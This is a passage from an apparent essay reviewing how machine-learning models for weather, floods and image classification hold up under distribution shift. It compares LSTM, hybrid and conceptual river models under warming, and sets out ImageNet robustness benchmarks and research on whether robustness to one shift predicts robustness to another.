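Wessel and colleagues claim only that any difficulty the AI systems had in extrapolating did not make their heat forecasts worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. Predicting a local temperature record is also an easier test than predicting the cyclones left out of the training data. A temperature unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Seville, so a network could predict it by translocation, applying what it learned from one place to another.

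Ensembles of this kind still have a weakness in forecasting tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested several on 178 storms. FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But FGN and GenCast, the network behind WeatherGen, tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble came closer.

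### Floods larger than those in training

Hydrologists have run similar tests on floods and drawn different conclusions. Bohl and colleagues report that Frame and colleagues (2022) found LSTMs tended to outperform conceptual and physically based models at predicting floods larger than any in the training data. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that a hybrid model did slightly better than an LSTM, which underestimated the most severe floods more than the hybrid did.

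These results are compatible. An LSTM can predict unprecedented floods better than a conventional model but worse than a hybrid, so whether it appears to extrapolate well depends partly on the model it is compared with. A test on floods moderately larger than those in training may also not reach the ceiling that Baste and colleagues calculated for their Swiss LSTM.

Other studies measure how much accuracy a model loses. Bohl and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2021), who found that LSTMs lost more accuracy than conceptual models when the climate became drier or wetter than it was in training. However, a model that starts with a higher score can lose more accuracy and still be the most accurate.

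### Alpine rivers before and after 1990

Bohl and colleagues measured both accuracy and loss of accuracy in 918 catchments little affected by reservoirs, in and around the Alps in southern Germany, Austria, Switzerland and eastern France. They trained the models on 1960 to 1990 and tested them on 2000 to 2023, when the median catchment was 1.4 °C warmer. They also separately scored each catchment's five warmest years, which were 2.0 °C warmer than the training period.

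They compared an LSTM, HBV, and a hybrid of the two like the one in the Swiss flood study. To test the models in new places as well as new years, they divided the catchments into five groups and held back one group at a time. They trained five LSTMs and five hybrids on the other four groups, then averaged the predictions of each type. HBV isn't trained across catchments, so they ran it with the parameters of the ten most similar catchments and averaged the results. They also calibrated a local HBV to each catchment's own flow record, which gave it information that the other models lacked.

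The table gives the median scores.

| Model | NSE, 1960–1990 | NSE, 2000–2023 | NSE, five warmest years | KGE, 1960–1990 | KGE, 2000–2023 | KGE, five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| HBV, local calibration | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

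The LSTM had the highest NSE in every period, but the hybrid model's KGE caught up with the LSTM's in the warmest years. In the median catchment, KGE fell between the two main periods by 0.05 for the LSTM and by 0.02 for both the hybrid model and HBV with borrowed parameters. Bohl and colleagues concluded that the hybrid model best balances accuracy and generalizability.

The differences are small, and an anonymous referee asked whether they might lie within the models' uncertainty. A statistical test across the catchments found that the LSTM's loss of KGE differed from that of the other two models. But the locally calibrated HBV also lost 0.05, the same as the LSTM, so conserving water and including equations for snow and soil don't guarantee a smaller loss. Part of the HBV's loss may reflect a close fit to the years used for calibration.

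One dataset can support both conclusions about floods, as its high flows show. The next table gives the median error in flow on days when the observed flow was in the top 1 per cent.

| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −8.2% | −13.8% | −13.3% |
| Hybrid | −11.8% | −13.3% | −10.7% |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | −17.7% | −18.5% | −16.4% |

In the warm years, the LSTM outperformed HBV, as it did in Frame and colleagues' comparison. But it underestimated high flows slightly more than the hybrid model did, as in Acuña Espinoza and colleagues' comparison, and its accuracy fell the most.

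### Three meanings of "generalizability"

In a comment on the preprint of *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Sacha Ruzzante asked in December 2025 what Bohl and colleagues meant by "generalizability". It could mean the highest accuracy in the warm period, the smallest loss of accuracy between the periods, or the most accurate prediction of how the river changes. Ruzzante considered the last most relevant to climate projections, which usually report a percentage change from the past, and gave this example of peak flows in cubic metres per second:

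| | Observed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold period | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Warm period | 150 | 135 | 148 |
| Change | +50% | +50% | +64% |

Model B is more accurate in the warm period, and its accuracy has improved. But model A predicts the change correctly because its error is 10 per cent in both periods.

Bohl and colleagues replied that they meant accuracy and stability together. They would still choose model A, because both models start with the same error and only model A's stays constant. In their view, an improvement in the warm period is also a warning, since it suggests that the model's accuracy depends on something like temperature. They didn't accept predicting the correct change as sufficient proof of generalizability, because a model can do so for the wrong reasons.

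This standard is stricter than having the smallest loss of accuracy, and the hybrid model doesn't always meet it. Between the two periods, its overestimate of the volume of water during droughts fell from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent, while the LSTM's changed only slightly, from 10.4 to 9.1 per cent. Ruzzante had pointed out this case.

Bohl and colleagues followed Ruzzante's suggestion to compare the observed and predicted changes. The final paper gives these median changes in average flow since 1960 to 1990:

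| | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | −4.6% | −9.4% |
| LSTM | −8.5% | −12.6% |
| Hybrid | −7.6% | −10.1% |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | −5.0% | −7.4% |

The best model for 2000 to 2023 therefore depends on which meaning of generalizability is used. The LSTM was the most accurate by NSE, the hybrid model and HBV lost the least accuracy, and HBV came closest to the observed change in average flow, although it predicted daily flow least accurately. The paper's abstract describes the hybrid model's predicted changes as agreeing well with observations, but for average flow this is clearly true only of the five warmest years.

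As in the Great Lakes experiment, the LSTM overestimated the loss of water. This time its predictions were compared with real rivers in real weather, so Klotz's objection to artificial warming doesn't apply. The cause may be different, however, because rain, snow and sunlight could have changed between the periods as well as temperature.

Ruzzante also noted that the LSTM lost the most accuracy in the warmest catchments, and suggested that this was because the training data contained no warmer ones. Bohl and colleagues agreed that training on catchments from warmer regions could help.

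### Where snow supplies much of the water

In catchments where more than 30 per cent of the precipitation fell as snow, the hybrid model lost its advantage. The accuracy of all three models fell by similar amounts there, and the LSTM remained the most accurate in every period. From 2000 to 2023, the LSTM underestimated average flow in these catchments by 7 per cent, the hybrid model by 14 per cent and HBV by 24 per cent.

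Rain gauges often miss some of the snow because the wind blows it past them. An LSTM can learn to compensate for this, as it can for other errors in the rain data, but HBV and the hybrid model must conserve the recorded water. Bohl and colleagues also left out the correction factor that hydrologists often use for snowfall.

The simulated snowpack supports this explanation. In the Swiss and Austrian catchments, the hybrid model underestimated the water stored as snow by 24 per cent in the cold period and by 33 per cent in the warmest years. HBV's underestimate grew from 22 to 37 per cent. Missing snowfall may not be the only reason, because HBV calculates melting from air temperature alone. A second referee pointed out that the snow data used for comparison come partly from models.

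### Mild warming and familiar storms

Differential split-sample tests can cover only the warming that has already happened. A river model that works at 1.4 or 2.0 °C of warming may not work at 4 °C, and the tests don't establish whether success under one shift predicts success under another. Storm tests have the same limit. Sun and colleagues trained networks on cyclones above 988 hPa and tested them on cyclones below 970 hPa, so their result is weak evidence about how a network would handle a storm only slightly stronger than those in training.

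There are also few extremes to test on. Sun and colleagues made 5,100 forecasts with each kind of network, but for only 20 storms. The hundreds of thousands of temperature records are not all independent, because one heatwave breaks records at many neighbouring locations over several days. Wessel and colleagues had only one year of forecasts and warn that individual events strongly affect their regional results.

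Removing known extremes also puts a network at a disadvantage it wouldn't have in normal use, because a forecasting service would train on every strong cyclone available. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a system trained on a worldwide database of past cyclones as well as on general weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made a day or more later. The experiment with FourCastNet doesn't show that such a system can't predict Category 5 storms. It is more relevant to a future storm stronger than any in the database, for which no training example exists.

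The test therefore evaluates a way of training networks rather than the network that goes into use, which is trained on the full record. Researchers can't run the test on that network because no known extremes remain outside its training data. Repeating the training also takes a lot of computing. Each copy of FourCastNet took about seven days on four graphics processors, so the 25 copies needed about 700 processor-days. Sun and colleagues had chosen FourCastNet partly because it takes much less computing to train than newer networks.

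## Whether passing one test predicts reliability under another shift

Hydrologists can test a river model on the warmest years so far, but they want to know whether a model that does well there is more likely to do well in a much warmer climate. To find out, researchers need to test many models under several shifts, and few studies in hydrology have done this. There is far more evidence for image classifiers, networks that name the main object in a photograph, because researchers have tested hundreds of them on the same unfamiliar pictures.

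Most of these tests start from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test photographs for which its first answer is correct.

### Damaged photographs and new photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the ImageNet-C test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They damaged ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions because the test was meant to measure how networks handle unfamiliar damage.

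They divided each network's error on the damaged photographs by that of AlexNet, an early and much less accurate network. By this measure, a later network called ResNet-50 scored 76.7 per cent, an apparent improvement of almost a quarter. But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on undamaged photographs. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared only the increase in error caused by the damage, ResNet-50 scored 105 per cent, slightly worse than AlexNet. Invented error rates show how both results can be true:

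| | Undamaged | Damaged | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Newer network | 20% | 62% | 42 points |
| Newer divided by older | 50% | 77.5% | 105% |

Some other designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, scored 62.2 per cent on the first and 80.1 per cent on the second.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 from 10,000 new photographs with no artificial damage. They collected the photographs from the website that had supplied the originals and gave the people checking the labels the same instructions. They wanted to know whether years of tuning on the same test photographs had inflated the published scores. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

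| Network | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |

If tuning had caused the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead they lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. A straight line described the results well:

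new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to how the photographs were selected. The selection relied on how often people agreed that a label fitted a photograph, and asking only a few people gives a noisy estimate of this. Engstrom and colleagues measured agreement again and corrected for the resulting bias, which left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

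### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They asked whether networks that withstand artificial damage also cope with natural changes, such as new photographs or objects in unusual settings. A more accurate network tends to do better at both, so they first subtracted the accuracy that its ordinary score would predict:

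effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy expected from the ordinary score

Taori and colleagues estimated the expected accuracy from 78 standard networks. In one of their examples, network A's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent on new photographs, and network B's falls from 90 to 76. The line for ImageNetV2 would predict 68.6 per cent for A and 79.7 for B, so their effective robustness (actual minus predicted accuracy) is +6.4 and −3.7 points. The original line was fitted on a transformed scale, which would change these figures somewhat. B is still one point more accurate on the new photographs and so the better choice for them, but A lost much less accuracy than expected, so its training or design may be worth copying.

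Among the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to fool a particular network, the correlation was −0.05.

Robustness to some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than average robustness across all corruptions did. But training networks on pictures with altered brightness didn't make them much more robust to new photographs. So a test that helps rank existing networks can still be a poor target for improving them.

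High effective robustness doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. On difficult video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But this training also lowered ordinary accuracy, and ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ResNet-50 networks trained without it.

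Larger and more varied training sets helped most consistently, though not always. One network trained with 300 million extra images reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another trained on the same collection gained nothing. Training on artificially altered pictures did help with some natural shifts. One network trained this way did 11.2 points better than expected on a set of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects.

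### What changed after 2020

The networks in those experiments had mostly learned from ImageNet alone. Many newer networks learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web images, including many that are blurred, noisy or badly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how such networks handle unfamiliar distortions. In their comparison of 58 networks, scores on ImageNet-C levelled off, while scores on six new distortions varied widely.

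One network trained on two billion web pictures recognised 99.8 per cent of undamaged photographs when choosing among 16 broad classes. Its accuracy fell to 88.2 per cent when a checkerboard of light and dark squares covered the photographs, and to 24.6 per cent when patches from other pictures covered them. Further training on the distortions raised accuracy on the patched photographs to 67.4 per cent, so the patches had not hidden all the useful information. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich had called classifiers "decidedly subhuman" at handling damaged pictures, but on these newer distortions the best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers in most conditions.

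*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting a network's accuracy on new pictures without the correct labels. One method uses the network's confidence in its answers. If a network is right on 80 per cent of familiar pictures, the method finds the confidence level that 80 per cent of its answers on those pictures exceed. If only 65 per cent of its answers on new pictures exceed that level, the predicted accuracy is 65 per cent. Across 1,444 networks and 29 datasets, most of the methods worked well for artificial corruptions but generally failed for natural shifts.

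Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, compared shifts directly, using language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested each model on seven unfamiliar datasets at several points during training. For each dataset, they calculated how far the model's score was above or below the score expected from its accuracy on familiar data, then checked whether these differences rose and fell together across the datasets.

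In one experiment, models' results on different unfamiliar datasets were not consistently related. Results on two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models gave no clearer pattern. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 96.1 per cent on familiar data and 86.0 per cent on one unfamiliar dataset, but 49.7 per cent on another, where guessing would score 50. The experiment covers a single task and two families of model, so other tasks may show more regular patterns, but it is a reason not to infer general robustness from one successful test.

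### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary accuracy is often a better guide. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line once both axes were rescaled to suit percentages. On ImageNetV2, the line explained 99.6 per cent of the variation among 219 networks. For satellite images, it explained 98.4 per cent, even though the training images dated from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. Models built with older methods often fell on the same line as neural networks, and longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line instead of off it.

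Miller and colleagues proposed a simple explanation. Suppose the examples of two classes form two round clouds of points, and a model draws a straight boundary between them. Its accuracy is Φ(z), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and z is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If a shift brings the clouds closer together or widens them, it multiplies every model's z by roughly the same factor k. Two invented models illustrate the effect of a mild shift and a severe one:

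| | Familiar data | Mild shift, k = 0.7 | Severe shift, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% (z = 1.28) | 82% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% (z = 0.84) | 72% | 57% |

Model A is better in every column, so its score on familiar data is a good reason to prefer it. But that score doesn't show whether A will lose 8 points or 30, and a model that is right 60 per cent of the time may be useless. To estimate k, someone has to test at least a few models on data from the new conditions for which the correct answers are known.

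### Where the relation fails or reverses

Miller and colleagues found no such line for networks that detect tumours in images of breast tissue. Networks with 95 per cent accuracy on slides from the hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent on slides from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the networks evidently varied in how much they depended on those details. Averaging ten training runs of each network didn't remove the variation.

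The linear relationship was also weak for some artificial changes. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of small photographs, accuracy on the originals explained only 44 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the noisy versions. It explained 93 per cent when the noise was correlated across pixels in the same way as the photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so independent noise adds variation that real pictures mostly lack. Networks that rely on fine differences between pixels may lose more accuracy from it than others that do equally well on the originals.

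The line relating models' accuracy on data like their training set to their accuracy on shifted data can depend on what they were trained on. In a test on camera-trap photographs of animals, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on the camera-trap photographs. A line fitted to one group could therefore predict the other group's accuracy poorly.

Models that score higher on ordinary test data can even do worse after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when the data are noisy and contain features irrelevant to the correct answer. For example, a network might use details of the stain to memorise mislabelled slides, which could do little harm at the same hospital but much more at another. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and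 colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in several real datasets. In such cases, choosing the model with the best ordinary score means rejecting models that would do better after the shift.

Ordinary accuracy also did not predict either consistency in the German flood models or errors under warming in Beucler and colleagues' two cloud networks.

### From the cool season to a later climate

In *No Epoch Like the Present* (May 2026), Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues tested whether networks that cope with the large yearly change in weather between winter and summer also cope with a change of climate. They trained small networks on ERA5 data to estimate monthly rainfall from air temperature, the amount of water vapour in the air and the height at which pressure falls to 500 hectopascals.

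They chose 200 combinations of settings at random, with two to six hidden layers and different widths, learning rates and types of unit. For each combination and region, they trained two separate networks:

| Test | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Cool season, 1979–2025 | Warm season, 1979–2025 |
| Climate | All months, 1979–1988 | All months, 2019–2025 |

They discarded settings that had fitted the training data poorly, then compared the errors in the two tests separately for the tropics and the middle latitudes of each hemisphere. In three of the four regions, settings with smaller errors after the change of season also tended to have smaller errors in the later climate, and the correlation was statistically significant.

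The strength of the correlation varied between regions, and even a statistically significant correlation could be weak. With 160 to 180 networks left after the exclusions, a correlation of about 0.15 would be significant at the 5 per cent level but explain only about 2 per cent of the variation.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues attribute the exception to the small effect of climate change compared with the seasons. If the networks' errors in the later climate all lie between 0.50 and 0.51, the differences are so small that chance can determine the networks' order. They propose checking for this by dividing each network's test error by its training error and seeing how much the ratio varies between networks. They describe this as a check that researchers can make in advance, but it requires test errors from the later climate, which are available for 2019 to 2025 but not for 2080.

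The comparison also doesn't account for ordinary accuracy, a step Taori and colleagues considered essential. Some settings may produce rainfall models with smaller errors in every season and decade. The two tests would then agree even if the seasonal test gave no information beyond an ordinary test score. Boglioni and colleagues' method could show whether this explains the agreement, and the 200 combinations of settings would be enough to try it.

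In a second experiment, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained 336 networks, including winning designs from a competition, to replace the small cloud simulations inside a climate model. They trained each network on one season and tested it on the others. Because some seasons are harder to predict, they divided each network's error on a test season by the error of a network of the same design trained on that season. This ratio tended to rise with the statistical distance between the training and test seasons, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.57 in the four regions. The underlying simulation has a stable climate, so this experiment can't show whether the seasonal results predict errors under warming.

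The overall difference between seasons was sometimes misleading. Networks trained on winter predicted the heat radiated down to the ground better in spring than in autumn, although spring differed more from winter overall. That heat depends mainly on the air's temperature and humidity, and spring was closer to winter in both. For some changes in cloud, networks trained on autumn did better in summer than networks trained on summer.

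A set of radiation equations with 38 adjustable parameters lost the least accuracy between seasons, but it was the least accurate on the season it was fitted to. An ordinary neural network lost more accuracy between seasons but was still more accurate than the more robust models in every season.

### When one shift can stand in for another

A test on one shift is most useful as a substitute for a test on another when both shifts change the inputs in similar ways and many models have been tested under both, with results that agree after accounting for accuracy on ordinary test data. The model in question should resemble those models, especially in its training data. Training on web pictures, for example, made the once unfamiliar images in ImageNet-C familiar. Even when these conditions hold, the substitute test can help researchers choose between models but can't establish how large the chosen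 model's error will be.

The change from winter to summer only partly meets the first condition. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues point out that the laws of physics are the same in both seasons and will stay the same in a warmer climate. But summer brings more sunlight as well as heat. A river model that uses temperature as a substitute for sunlight, as the Great Lakes LSTM may have done, could pass a winter-to-summer test because of that mistake and then predict too much evaporation when only the temperature rises.

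Researchers could look for such cases in simulations by training many networks on one simulated season, testing them on another season and on a climate four degrees warmer, and checking whether the same networks do well in both tests. They could then examine any networks that do well only in the seasonal test for shortcuts of this kind.
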